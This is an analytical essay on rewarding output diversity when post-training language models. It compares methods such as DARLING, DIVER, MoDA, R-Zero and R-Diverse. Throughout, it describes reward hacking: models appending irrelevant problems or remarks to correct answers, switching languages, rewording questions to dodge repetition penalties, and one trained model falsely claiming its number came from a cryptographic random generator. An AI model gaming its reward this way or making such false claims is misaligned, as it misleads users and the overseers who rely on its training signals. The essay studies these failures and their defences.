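Every diversity score captures some differences between texts and misses others. BLEU counts shared words without regard to meaning. An embedding reduces a text to a few hundred numbers, so two different proofs of the same theorem can have similar embeddings, while adding an unrelated closing paragraph to a text can change its embedding a lot.

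A model can raise its diversity score by finding a new idea or by changing something else the score responds to, such as wording or length. Rewording an answer is much easier than finding a new idea, especially one that also leads to the right answer.

A model can game a diversity score without noticing the loophole or planning to use it, because frequent responses get more reinforcement than rare ones. Suppose a model adds an unneeded remark to one response in 20 and finds a new method in one response in 1,000. If both earn the same bonus, the remarks get 50 times as much reinforcement, which makes them even more common. Hu and colleagues point out that the incentive to game the score is greatest on hard problems, where the model rarely earns the reward for a correct answer but can still earn one for being different.

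However, the rest of the reward can offset what a model gains by gaming a diversity score. If an unneeded remark loses as much for quality as it gains for diversity, training won't favour it. The sceptic's argument therefore assumes that some easy change will always raise the diversity score without an equal loss elsewhere in the reward, and that the model will find it before training ends. Experiments on particular scores can't show that every diversity score will be gamed.

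A measure's blind spot is also easy to mistake for hacking. A measure may give repetitive outputs a high score because it cannot detect the repetition. The Olmo 3 models' outputs became more varied in wording but narrower in meaning, although nobody had rewarded the models for either change. A better measure fixes a blind spot, but a model that adapts to one measure may also adapt to a better one. If the unwanted outputs change when the measure changes, that is a good sign the model is adapting to it.

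### Correct answers with something added

*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest example. The method samples several responses to a prompt, embeds them and puts the similarity of each pair into a matrix *L*. The determinant of *L*, which measures diversity, is zero if two responses have the same embedding and largest if all the embeddings are unrelated.

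The determinant was chosen because a simpler score, the average distance between responses, has a known loophole. Two answers that are far apart are enough to make the average large. In a small test, models were trained to recommend a city to visit, and each was then asked 100 times. After ordinary GRPO, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times. After training with the average distance, it recommended New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. After training with the determinant, it named eleven cities, though Budapest still came up 45 times.

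For the main experiments, response *i* gets the bonus

*a* · ln[det(*L* + *I*) / det(*L*₋ᵢ + *I*)]

where *a* is the weight on diversity, *L*₋ᵢ is the matrix without response *i*, and *I* adds 1 to each entry on the diagonal so that the logarithm stays finite. With only two responses, whose embeddings have a similarity of *c*, the bonus is *a* · ln[(4 − *c*²)/2].

Chen and colleagues trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on GSM8K. When the quality reward checked only the final answer, the model learned to solve the problem, state the answer and then write something irrelevant. In one example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then moved on to a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

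This raises the bonus under the formula. If two correct solutions have a similarity of 0.95 and the weight is 1, each gets a bonus of 0.44. If unrelated endings lower the similarity to 0.3, the bonus rises to 0.67. Both final answers are still correct, so each solution gains the extra 0.23 without losing any reward for correctness.

To fix this, Chen and colleagues multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that irrelevant text would lower the term. The model still added text, but now added text that resembled the prompt. One response correctly finds that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours, then asks how many minutes Bobby walks his dog and answers that too.

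They give one example of each hack and don't report how often either occurred. But the padding changed when the score changed, which is hard to explain as a blind spot.

The hack did not appear when a reward model, a network that scores the quality of a whole response, replaced the answer check. With this reward, the diversity term raised the share of GSM8K problems that the model solved at least once in ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same (76.3%, compared with 76.8% for GRPO). This is good evidence that training a model to increase a diversity score need not produce this kind of padding, but the reward has to assess more than the final answer.

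Such a judge offers only limited protection if the diversity bonus outweighs it. In one test on general instructions, Chen and colleagues kept the reward model but added 0.1 to the diagonal instead of 1, which strengthens the diversity term. The share of distinct words rose from 0.28 to 0.57, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

### One type of question in 22 clusters

R-Zero's proposer has a similar incentive, because its repetition penalty depends on shared wording. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues examined a sample of 200 questions from the fifth round. Three types made up 59.5% of the sample, but BLEU clustering split the largest type into 22 clusters. They show a pair of questions that construct the same sequence and ask for the same computation, which BLEU puts in different clusters because their wording and term numbering differ.

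Splitting a type in this way makes the penalty much smaller. Suppose 60 questions in a batch of 200 are the same type. If they form one cluster, each question's penalty is 60/200, or 0.30. If BLEU splits them evenly into 22 clusters, each cluster contains about 2.7 questions, and the penalty falls to about 0.014.

The difference can determine which questions the proposer learns to write. Suppose a question of the common type splits the solver's answers evenly and earns the full difficulty reward of 0.5, while a question of a new type earns 0.3. With the penalty for a single cluster, the common question gets 0.20 and the new one gets 0.295, so training favours the new type. With the penalty for 22 clusters, the common question gets 0.486, so training favours the common type.

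The questions in R-Zero's training data became much more concentrated in a few types. Li and colleagues sampled questions from each round and found that the five most common types made up 17.0% in the first round and 69.0% in the fifth.

These figures show that the penalty missed the repetition, but not that the proposer learned to evade it. Sixty variations on one problem would differ somewhat in wording even without a penalty, and BLEU would split those up too. *R-Diverse* found that the penalty fell while the questions grew more alike, which is somewhat stronger evidence of evasion because the reward favoured that outcome. A direct test would run the same loop without the penalty and count the clusters per type. If the largest type still split into about 22 clusters, the proposer was probably not evading the penalty.

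In either case, the proposer receives almost no penalty for repeating itself. But a measure that compares the mathematics instead of the wording should work well if BLEU merely had a blind spot, and should stop working sooner if the proposer was adapting.

### Training a classifier to recognise differences

Defenders of diversity signals can accept all this and reply that BLEU and general-purpose embeddings are poor measures. Li and colleagues make this case in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their method, DARLING, uses a classifier that decides whether two responses are equivalent. For response *i* in a group of *n*, the reward is

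quality of *i* × (number of other responses that differ from *i*) / (*n* − 1)

One classifier was trained on human judgements of general responses and agreed with people on 78% of held-out examples. For maths, a second classifier was trained on labels from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which judged whether pairs of solutions used different strategies. The classifier agreed with the larger model on 89% of 200 held-out examples, but this figure does not measure agreement with mathematicians.

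DARLING's results on maths are strong. After training with DARLING, Qwen3-4B-Base solved an average of 26.9% of problems on a single attempt across four competition benchmarks, compared with 23.4% after GRPO. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 61.0% at least once after DARLING and 53.4% after GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter model also improved on both measures.

To test how much the classifier mattered, the researchers replaced it with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response, again multiplied by quality. The model gamed this score. In the printed example, it gives its final answer, 8, and then discusses which parts were tough, what it learned and how hard the problem would be for a contestant. Other responses switched to another language. Accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, slightly worse than with no diversity reward.

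This is essentially the same hack as on GSM8K, and multiplying diversity by quality didn't stop it. Since the rest of the reward was the same, the improvement with DARLING probably came from the classifier. A classifier trained to compare strategies is unlikely to count a closing remark about difficulty as a new strategy.

However, 78% accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't guarantee 78% accuracy during training, which favours whatever responses the classifier scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Some of DARLING's examples raise this concern. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 53 all four times. After training with DARLING, it answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, but in three of those responses it claimed that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, although it was only writing text.

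In another example, the user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and doesn't want to hear the reasoning. The trained model recommends the same shop, Bellroy, in two of its four responses, each time with several sentences of reasons. The researchers regard the two responses as meaningfully different because the reasons differ. If the classifier also classes them as different, a model can earn credit for diversity by explaining the same choice in more detail. A few examples can't show how common this is, but the sceptic would predict this kind of shortcut.

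### Rewarding diversity only in correct answers

Another approach is to keep a cheap measure of diversity and restrict who gets the bonus. Hu and colleagues do this in a method called DIVER. If a response is correct, its reward is

1 + *w* · min(*d*, *m*)

where *d* is its diversity, *m* is a cap and *w* is a weight that decreases during training. If it is wrong, it gets no bonus. They measure *d* either by wording, as the average of one minus the BLEU score against each other response, or by equations, as the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response.

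They tested the condition by changing which responses could earn the bonus. When wrong responses could earn it, whether or not correct ones could too, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but accuracy was still poor, so the model was probably exploiting the bonus in other ways too. Accuracy held up when only correct responses could earn the bonus.

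Using both diversity measures together, DIVER raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six maths benchmarks to 43.1, compared with 40.7 for a version of GRPO that Hu and colleagues adjusted to encourage exploration. On three benchmarks outside maths, DIVER averaged 58.8 and the adjusted GRPO averaged 55.2.

The condition alone can't explain why DIVER avoided the GSM8K hack, because the padded responses there were correct. The cap may have helped, since further padding earns nothing once a response reaches it. Differences in models and diversity measures may also have mattered, and the experiments don't separate these causes. Hu and colleagues offer some evidence against widespread padding. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to rank responses from several training methods on qualities that included relevance and efficiency, and it ranked DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases.

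Padding can still raise a solution's score on the equation measure. Suppose a solution contains five formulas, all of which also appear in other responses, so its diversity is zero. If it adds three true but useless formulas that no other response contains, such as 17² = 289, its diversity rises to 3/8, or 0.375. With a cap of 0.3, the solution would get the full bonus. The decreasing weight may not help much, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight when every answer in a group is correct.

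DIVER also requires known correct answers. EVOL-RL, a 2025 method for training without them, uses a majority vote instead. A response that agrees with the majority always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and novelty only affects the order within each of those two sets. The novelty score compares responses by their embeddings, so reasoning that differs from the rest of the group scores higher.

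This prevents an answer from winning just because it is unusual. But if most of the solver's attempts agree on the wrong number of divisors for 360, the novelty reward encourages many routes to that number. The reward may still be worthwhile, since varied reasoning can prevent the votes from converging too early. Padding that doesn't change the answer also passes the vote, so EVOL-RL relies on its embeddings being insensitive to padding. On GSM8K, embeddings were sensitive to it.

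### A quality gate and a list of penalties

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines several of these protections in a method called MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, with instructions as plain as "You are role 3". Its reward is a weighted sum of a quality score and a diversity score, minus penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors such as mentioning the role number. The diversity score counts only if the response passes a quality gate.

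Each response's diversity score is (1 − s)/2, where s is its similarity to the closest other response. This stops roles from scoring well by splitting into groups that repeat the same answer, which average distance would allow. If three roles say New Orleans and three say Asheville, with each group using identical wording, the average distance is large, but every response has an identical neighbour and scores zero.

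The gate adapts to each prompt. Before training, a reward model scores five responses from the original model, and the threshold is

lowest score + *k* · (highest score − average score)

where *k* is a constant. An easy prompt therefore gets a higher threshold than one on which the original model did badly. The gate isn't necessarily strict, though. If the five scores have a minimum of 2, an average of 5 and a maximum of 7, then *k* = 0.5 gives a threshold of 3. A response could be clearly worse than the original model's average and still qualify for the diversity reward.

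MoDA raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks from 62.9% to 73.2% with hidden reasoning switched off. The model's embedding diversity on open-ended prompts rose from 0.132 to 0.482. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, it produced 40 different shades, up from about 18 before training. *Forty Shades of Blue* also reports training Qwen3-8B with DARLING. Accuracy was then 57.9% or 62.7%, depending on the training data, and diversity rose less than with MoDA. This is weak evidence against DARLING, because researchers don't always tune a competing method as carefully as their own, but it suggests that DARLING's gains don't transfer automatically.

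The experiments that remove parts of MoDA's reward are more informative. A model trained only for diversity became the most varied, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in its different roles. Without the language penalty, quality dropped in some runs because the model mixed languages. The quality gate alone did not prevent this shortcut to a higher diversity score, so MoDA needed a separate penalty for it.

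This partly supports the sceptic, because each penalty blocks a trick someone has already thought of. The added question about Bobby's dog was in the right language and format and wasn't especially long, so it would probably have avoided all three penalties, leaving only the reward model to catch it.

The gate doesn't reliably protect quality on new tasks either. With hidden reasoning on, MoDA more than tripled Qwen3-8B's embedding diversity on NoveltyBench, a test that calls for varied answers, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. GLM-4-9B, a model from another family, also lost quality there, falling from 4.14 to 2.70, although its average accuracy on the general benchmarks rose.

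One of the printed examples shows how an embedding can miss repetition among different answers. The prompt asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model answers *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA's six roles name six different books, but four of them are *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These answers are more varied, but the model seems to have found some of them by association with the word "night" rather than by thinking of different highly regarded books.

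### Adding, multiplying and gating

The example below compares four answers to the same maths problem. The first is correct and uses the usual method. The second is correct and uses a new method. The third is the usual solution followed by an irrelevant problem, and the fourth is wrong but unusual. The numbers are invented, but the diversity scores follow the pattern of the GSM8K hack, where padding looked like variety.

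The table shows the total reward under each design. The upper half uses a checker that evaluates only the final answer, and the lower half uses a judge that evaluates the whole response. The weight on diversity is 1 throughout.

| | Usual method | New method | Usual method with padding | Wrong but unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **Quality from the final answer** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
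| Added | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Multiplied | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gated on correctness, bonus capped at 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Quality from the whole response** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Added | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Multiplied | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Gated at a quality of 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the checker looks only at the final answer, padding scores higher than the new method when the scores are added or multiplied. With a capped bonus, they score the same.

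Adding the scores also makes the result depend heavily on the weight given to diversity. With a weight of 2, the wrong answer would get 1.8 and the usual correct one 1.4, so the model would learn to prefer an unusual mistake to an ordinary solution. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, adding diversity with a weight of 1 made little difference, while weights of 10 and 100 produced much more variety but lowered accuracy when the model answered in its different roles.

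Multiplying gives wrong answers no reward, but it also reduces the reward for ordinary correct answers. In the upper half of the table, the usual correct solution gets a multiplied reward of 0.2, which is below the average of 0.4, so GRPO makes it less likely. With the gate, the same solution gets 1.2, which is above the average of 1.05, so it becomes more likely.

This can weaken learning when a model has only one way of solving a problem. Suppose seven of eight responses are correct and use the same method. If DARLING's classifier labels only the wrong response as different, each correct response gets a reward of 1/7. Its advantage is then about +0.018 (DARLING doesn't divide by the standard deviation), compared with +0.125 if only correctness counted. It is unclear whether this matters in practice, since DARLING's accuracy went up.

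A judge that reads the whole response changes the results more than the choice of formula does. The new method now ranks first under all three designs. Padding still earns more than the usual solution when the scores are added or multiplied, and it earns less only with the gate. That protection depends on the judge's score near the threshold, since a padded answer given 0.6 instead of 0.4 would pass the gate and earn 1.4, the same as the new method.

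Whether quality and diversity scores are added or multiplied may matter less when the diversity measure is good. DARLING compared the two methods using the same diversity classifier, after putting both scores on the same scale. Multiplying won 55.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and adding won 53.2%. On creative writing, adding was slightly ahead. But measuring diversity by word sequences instead of the classifier led to hacking even with multiplication.

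Padding that leaves the answer correct is the hardest case for all these designs, though it may also be the least harmful for a solver. The response takes longer to generate and is annoying to read, but the model can still solve the problem. In the experiment with four-word sequences, accuracy on a single attempt fell by less than one percentage point compared with GRPO. That is not yet a collapse if the standard is keeping accuracy on outside problems.

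A proposer's reward is more vulnerable to gaming than a solver's, because the proposer's outputs become the solver's training data. DIVER can use an answer key to decide which responses deserve a diversity bonus, but a new question has no answer key, and an ambiguous one can still earn R-Zero's full difficulty reward. DARLING, DIVER, EVOL-RL and MoDA all train a model to respond to supplied prompts, so their success is good evidence that a solver's diversity reward can resist gaming for the length of a training run. It is much weaker evidence for a proposer, which would need a judge of whether its questions make sense before a gate could protect its diversity reward in the same way.

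## The case that a better similarity measure with a memory is enough

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within a single batch. A designer could change both features, so this penalty's failure doesn't show that every penalty on a proposer will fail. Li, He and colleagues, who built R-Diverse, argue that these two weaknesses explain why early gains in self-play turn into a decline. In their plain-language summary, they claim that models keep improving for many more rounds once both are fixed.

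On this view, a proposer needs a similarity measure that detects when two questions are the same exercise, and a memory of earlier rounds to compare new questions against. It doesn't need human-written problems or a separate check that its questions make sense.

### How a proposer returns to old questions

Suppose that in the first round, the solver's answers to divisor questions disagree, so those questions earn a difficulty reward of 0.4. The solver trains on them, its answers start to agree, and the reward drops to 0.1. Sequence questions now earn more, so the proposer moves to those in the second round. While the solver practises sequences, it gets worse at divisors and its answers to them disagree again. By the third round, divisor questions earn 0.4 again, and the proposer can go back to them. R-Zero's penalty doesn't catch this repetition, because the old divisor questions aren't in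 the current batch.

Li, He and colleagues call this "mode cycling". Their evidence is that R-Zero's new questions increasingly resembled those of earlier rounds. But this would also happen if the proposer simply kept generating the same types of question. *Questioning the Questions* found that R-Zero's questions became increasingly concentrated in a few types, which fits that explanation at least as well as it fits cycling. Demonstrating cycling would require showing that a type of question became rare and then common again.

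A memory penalises both patterns, so the remedy is the same whichever one occurs. But if divisor questions earn high rewards again because the solver has forgotten how to do them, returning to them is useful practice, and a penalty would discourage it. R-Diverse therefore also replays old questions to the solver.

The examples of repetition in *R-Diverse* support the need for a memory more clearly than the need for a new measure. One example is three wordings of a question about arranging the letters of MATHEMATICS so that no two vowels touch. Li, He and colleagues suggest that these might pass a BLEU-based filter, but the BLEU scores between them are about 0.63, 0.57 and 0.48, high enough for R-Zero to cluster all three together if they appear in the same batch. R-Zero never compared them because they came from different rounds.

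In another example, the questions ask for the smallest *n* such that *n*, *n* + 1 and *n* + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, and only the numbers change. Their BLEU scores are 0.72 or more, so R-Zero would cluster them too. The remaining example does need a better measure, because its two stories about painting a row of houses so that neighbours differ in colour share little wording.

### Comparing solutions instead of wording

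R-Diverse compares questions by how one would solve them. A code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each question into a Python function. Its prompt requires every number in the question to become a default argument, and it forbids comments and descriptive names such as "apple" or "speed". "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" might become:

```python
def solver(n1=360):
    x = 0
    for a in range(1, n1 + 1):
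        if n1 % a == 0:
            x += 1
    return x
```

The question "Find the number of factors of 360" should produce the same function, and the question about 540 should change only the default value. Another model, Jina-Code-Embeddings-1.5B, then turns each function into an embedding. The similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

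R-Diverse doesn't run the programs, so they don't have to be correct. Li, He and colleagues argue that the comparison needs only the right operations in the right order, which even a faulty program usually has.

Within a batch, the penalty has the same form as R-Zero's, but the clusters depend on the programs. The extra models don't make training slower. A round takes about 6 hours on Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 7.5 for R-Zero, though part of the speedup comes from better scheduling.

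The translation also hides mistakes in the questions. The prompt instructs the code-writing model to ignore flaws in a question and write code for the most likely intended meaning. One example in the prompt asks for a velocity and supplies a distance, a voltage and a time, and the sample answer divides distance by time. Something similar may happen with the house-painting questions, one of which gives each of 20 houses a "unique" color from a palette of ten, which is impossible if taken literally. Comparing the programs can still show that the two stories contain the same exercise, but the similarity score doesn't show that one of them may have no answer.

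### Working out the memory penalty

At the end of each round, R-Diverse stores the questions that passed the agreement gate, along with their embeddings and pseudo-labels. For a new question *q*, let *M* be its similarity to the closest stored question and *A* its average similarity to all of them. The memory penalty is

*P*(*q*) = 0.5 · max(0, *M* − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, *A* − 0.25)

and the proposer's reward is

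min(*s*, 1 − *s*) − (size of the question's cluster) / (size of the batch) − *P*(*q*)

where *s* is again the share of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer.

The divisor question from R-Zero, with *s* = 0.6 and a cluster of 16 in a batch of 128, has a difficulty reward of 0.4 and a batch penalty of 0.125. If its similarity to the closest stored question is 0.9 and its average similarity is 0.35, the memory penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, which lowers the total reward from 0.275 to 0.025. An equally difficult question that is alone in its cluster, with a closest similarity of 0.6 and an average of 0.27, has a memory penalty of 0.06 and a total reward of about 0.33.

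The penalty includes the average similarity because the closest match doesn't show how often a type of question has come up. Suppose the memory holds 10,000 questions, 2,000 of them about divisors, and the typical similarity is 0.8 between two divisor questions and 0.2 between unrelated questions. A new divisor question then has an average similarity of 0.32, which adds 0.035 to its penalty. A new question of a type with only ten stored examples has an average of almost exactly 0.2 and gets no such addition, even if one of the ten is a very close match.

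With these similarities, a type reaches the threshold of 0.25 only when it makes up at least a twelfth of the memory. If a proposer rotated evenly through thirteen types, none would reach the threshold, so only the closest match would count against the proposer.

The penalty is also too weak to rule out copying. An exact copy of a stored question has *M* = 1, so with an average of 0.35 its memory penalty is 0.30. If the copy still splits the solver's answers evenly and is alone in its cluster, its reward is about 0.19, the same as for a completely new question on which eight of ten attempts agree. The solver has often trained on the old question, so its answers may agree more, which would lower the copy's reward. But copying remains worthwhile when the solver still finds the old question hard.

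Starting in the second round, R-Diverse draws 30% of the solver's training data in each round from the memory. These questions keep their old pseudo-labels. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which describes a different self-play loop, uses 20% replay for similar reasons: to limit drift and keep earlier families of problems in the data. It also updates the difficulty ratings of replayed problems as the solver changes.

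### Results over five rounds

The table shows R-Diverse's average score on seven maths benchmarks after each round.

| Round | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| 1 | 48.98 | 54.18 |
| 2 | 50.07 | 54.70 |
| 3 | 50.68 | 55.40 |
| 4 | 51.63 | 55.95 |
| 5 | 52.59 | 56.46 |

In the same experiments, R-Zero peaked near 49.1 on the smaller model and fell to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost back to where it started. On the larger model, it peaked at 54.7 and fell to 53.1. R-Diverse finished 9.7 points ahead on the smaller model and 3.4 ahead on the larger one. This is the best evidence for the view, since the two methods share the same basic loop and differ mainly in the similarity measure and the memory.

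Most of R-Diverse's improvement came in the first round, when the memory was still empty. On the smaller model, that round added 6.40 of the 10.01 points. Any benefit from the memory can only appear in the later rounds, where R-Diverse gained another 3.61 points while R-Zero declined.

The 3.61-point gain is less steady than the averages suggest. Nearly three quarters of it came from two competition benchmarks, AMC and AIME 2024. Scores also varied widely on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have only 30 problems each. Between the first and second rounds, one rose by 9.48 points and the other fell by the same amount. With swings this large, the average rose every time partly by luck, although it did so on both models.

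The later gains were also confined to maths, the subject of the generated questions. On three benchmarks of general reasoning, the smaller model trained with R-Diverse averaged 31.5 after the third round and 31.4 after the fifth, both above R-Zero's 29.8.

The advantage may also be smaller than these results suggest. In an independent rerun in *Questioning the Questions*, R-Diverse's best round scored less than a point higher than R-Zero's.

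### Which parts made the difference

Li, He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with parts of R-Diverse removed. The full method scored 52.59.

| Removed | Maths average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Memory penalty and replay | 49.62 | −2.97 |
| Memory penalty only | 49.88 | −2.71 |
| Closest-match term only | 50.60 | −1.99 |
| Average-similarity term only | 50.64 | −1.95 |
| Replay only | 51.18 | −1.41 |
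| Skill measure | 50.50 | −2.09 |
| Translation into code | 50.79 | −1.80 |
| Embedding-based comparison | 51.05 | −1.54 |

Replay seems to help mainly when the memory penalty is active. With the penalty, removing replay lowers the score by 1.41 points. Without it, adding replay raises the score by only 0.26, the difference between the first two rows. This fits the idea that pushing the proposer toward new questions leaves old skills unpracticed, and that replay makes up for it.

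Replay may also help because the old questions have more accurate labels than the new ones. This would happen if pseudo-labels became less accurate with every round, as they did in R-Zero. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from the prevention of forgetting. Replaying the old questions with fresh labels would separate the two effects.

The skill measure matters too, and translating questions into code seems to be an important part of it. Without the translation, the skill measure added only 0.29 points to the score.

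These comparisons give one score per version rather than one per round, so they don't show which part prevents the decline. If the scores come from the fifth round, even the version without a memory was 6.7 points above R-Zero, and a better similarity measure was enough to avoid most of the collapse. If they are the best scores from any round, the version without a memory was only about half a point above R-Zero's peak and may have declined afterwards. Scoring each version after every round for ten rounds would settle this, preferably over several runs, since some of the differences are small enough to be noise.

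### What it means that half the questions were repeats

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged whether each new question was a duplicate by comparing it with the three most similar ones in the memory. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero, while for R-Diverse it started at 59% and ended at 53%.

Even with a memory and a better measure, more than half of the questions were repeats by this standard, but the standard is strict. GPT-4o was instructed to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, and to count two problems as duplicates if they need the same core technique, such as modular arithmetic. By that rule, most exercises in a textbook chapter would be duplicates of each other. The comparison between the two methods is therefore more informative than either percentage.

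A growing memory makes matches more likely even if the proposer doesn't change, so the rise for R-Zero isn't clear evidence that its proposer became more repetitive. Suppose a proposer chooses at random among 1,000 equally likely types of question. With 1,000 questions in the memory, about 63% of new questions belong to a type already in it. With 2,000, about 86% do. R-Diverse's six-point drop is therefore more impressive than it sounds, since its share of duplicates fell while its memory grew.

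But the check depends on R-Diverse's own measure, which selects the three stored questions that GPT-4o sees. If the proposer learned to reword old exercises so that they led to different code, the true matches might not be among the three, and GPT-4o would label the question new. Selecting the stored questions with an unrelated measure would test for this.

Replay makes the training data even more repetitive. If 30% of the data is replayed and 53% of the rest are repeats, only about a third of the solver's training questions are new. The solver improved anyway, so either it needs only a modest number of new questions, or many of the questions counted as repeats differed enough to be useful. Either way, its improvement is evidence against the claim that self-play works only if the proposer stops repeating itself.

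Some repetition may be worth keeping. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues used a frozen copy of the base model to judge whether each question was the same exercise as any of eight others from its batch. A question with even one match lost its difficulty reward. When they compared each question with sixteen others instead, the five most common question types fell from 30.0% to 16.8% of the fourth round's training data, but maths scores were lower in every round. They suggest that the stricter test also removed harder versions of familiar exercises, which the solver could still learn from.

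### OCNR's detector of familiar problems

A program shows what a question requires in principle, but how novel the question is can depend on the solver. *OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures novelty relative to the solver. It trains a small detector to recognise problems like those the solver has already trained on, and the proposer receives less reward for questions that the detector classifies as familiar. The detector can be added to an existing self-play loop without changing the rest.

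The detector uses the solver's own internal representation of a question. The last layer of the solver's network produces a list of numbers for each token, and averaging these lists gives one vector for the whole question. Questions that the solver processes in similar ways should have similar vectors. Unlike R-Diverse, the detector needs no outside model to write or embed code.

*Questioning the Questions* describes in more detail its own implementation, which uses settings from the OCNR paper. The detector has one centre, a point in the space of these vectors that it adjusts during training. It learns to distinguish questions the solver trained on from held-back ones, so OCNR generates twice as many candidate questions as it needs, 20,000 per round in that implementation. The proposer's reward then includes a novelty score based on distance, with a weight of 0.3.

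A single centre may be too simple for a history with several separate topics. If the vectors lay on a line, with old algebra questions at −1 and old geometry questions at +1, a centre halfway between them would be at 0, where there are no old questions. A new type of question at 0 would look completely familiar, while another algebra question at −1 would look more novel. Training against held-back questions may move the centre to a better place, but a single centre still can't cover two distant groups without also covering the gap between them. R-Diverse's closest-match term avoids this problem because it compares a new question with each old one.

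Lee and colleagues report consistent improvements on maths and coding benchmarks. In their abstract, they say the method "mitigates" the decline, but in their summary for general readers they say it "prevents" the decline and lets models improve for "many more training rounds". The second claim is stronger, since a method that only postponed the decline would still mitigate it. In the five-round rerun in *Questioning the Questions*, OCNR's best round was about half a point above R-Zero's.

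### Counting visits to a fixed map

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, takes a simpler approach. His method, Prism, divides mathematics into 128 regions before training begins, by clustering the embeddings of about 12,500 problems from an existing dataset. It then counts how often the proposer visits each region and carries the counts over from round to round. The reward for a question is

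*g* · (1 + 5 · exp(−*n*/*n̄*))

where *n* is the visit count of the question's region and *n̄* is the average count over all regions. The factor *g* depends on how often the solver's attempts agree. It is 1 when 75% of them agree, and 0 when fewer than 50% or more than 90% do.

For a question with *g* = 1, the reward is 6 in a region with no visits, 2.84 in one with an average number, and 1.68 in one with twice the average. This gives the proposer a strong incentive to spread its questions across regions, but none to write questions that are far too easy or that draw widely varying answers from the solver, because *g* is then zero.

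Prism beat five other self-play methods on six of seven maths benchmarks, leading R-Zero by 3.98 points on AMC and by 3.68 on Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems. Mishra also starts each round's proposer from the latest solver instead of the previous proposer, so the counts may not account for all of the improvement. He acknowledges that the loop uses some outside material, because the map comes from problems that people wrote.

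Mishra proposes that broader coverage delays the feedback loop behind the collapse, which is also a more modest claim than saying that memory is enough.

### Blind spots in a frozen encoder

R-Diverse and Prism both use encoders that stay fixed during training. This keeps measurements comparable from round to round, but it also means the proposer can exploit any mistake in the encoder for as long as training lasts.

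Comparing programs can make problems look more alike or more different than they are. Many competition problems ask for the smallest positive integer with some property, and the obvious program for all of them counts upwards and tests each number. A question about divisors and one about repeating decimals could produce similar code even though solving them by hand requires different ideas. R-Diverse would then discourage useful variety. A proposer could also take an old exercise and ask for the answer's remainder after division by 7, then for the sum of its digits. This would change the program more than the mathematics, so R-Diverse could treat the exercise as new.

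Prism's map is coarser. A proposer could write one template for each of the 128 regions and repeat those templates indefinitely, and the visit counts would be perfectly balanced because they don't measure repetition within a region.

Researchers have observed blind spots in simpler measures. BLEU splits a single type of question into many clusters, and general-purpose embeddings rewarded padding in solutions to GSM8K problems. Blind spots in R-Diverse's code embeddings have so far been argued for but not observed. The repeats that GPT-4o identified aren't evidence of them, because the matching questions were the ones the code embeddings had ranked closest. In those cases, the measure detected the repetition, but the penalty was too weak to stop it. A stronger penalty might help, though the experiment with sixteen comparisons suggests it could also reduce accuracy.

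A good measure may also not be enough by itself. Li, Huang and colleagues ran their loop for ten rounds with the novelty judge but without their check for invalid questions. The loop reached a higher peak than R-Zero, then collapsed late in the run. Their judge looked past the wording of questions but compared them only within a batch, so a memory might still have prevented the collapse. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that no reward it tested could prevent collapse without a strict filter on the training data.

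### A detector that changes with the solver

OCNR's detector could be harder to game than a fixed one, because its measurements change whenever the solver does. A trick that moves a question away from the centre in one round may not work in the next, after the solver has trained on questions that use it.

The same dependence could also be a weakness. If the solver starts treating different questions alike, their vectors may move closer together. The detector would then be worse at distinguishing new types of question from old ones when variety is most needed. In the extreme case, every question in a group would get the same novelty score, and GRPO would cancel it out, so the score would have no effect on training.

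The detector may also fall behind the solver. In the implementation by Li, Huang and colleagues, it gets one training update per round while the solver gets fifteen. If its centre reflects how an earlier solver represented the old questions, those questions could start to look new only because the solver has changed. The KL penalty on the solver limits how fast this can happen.

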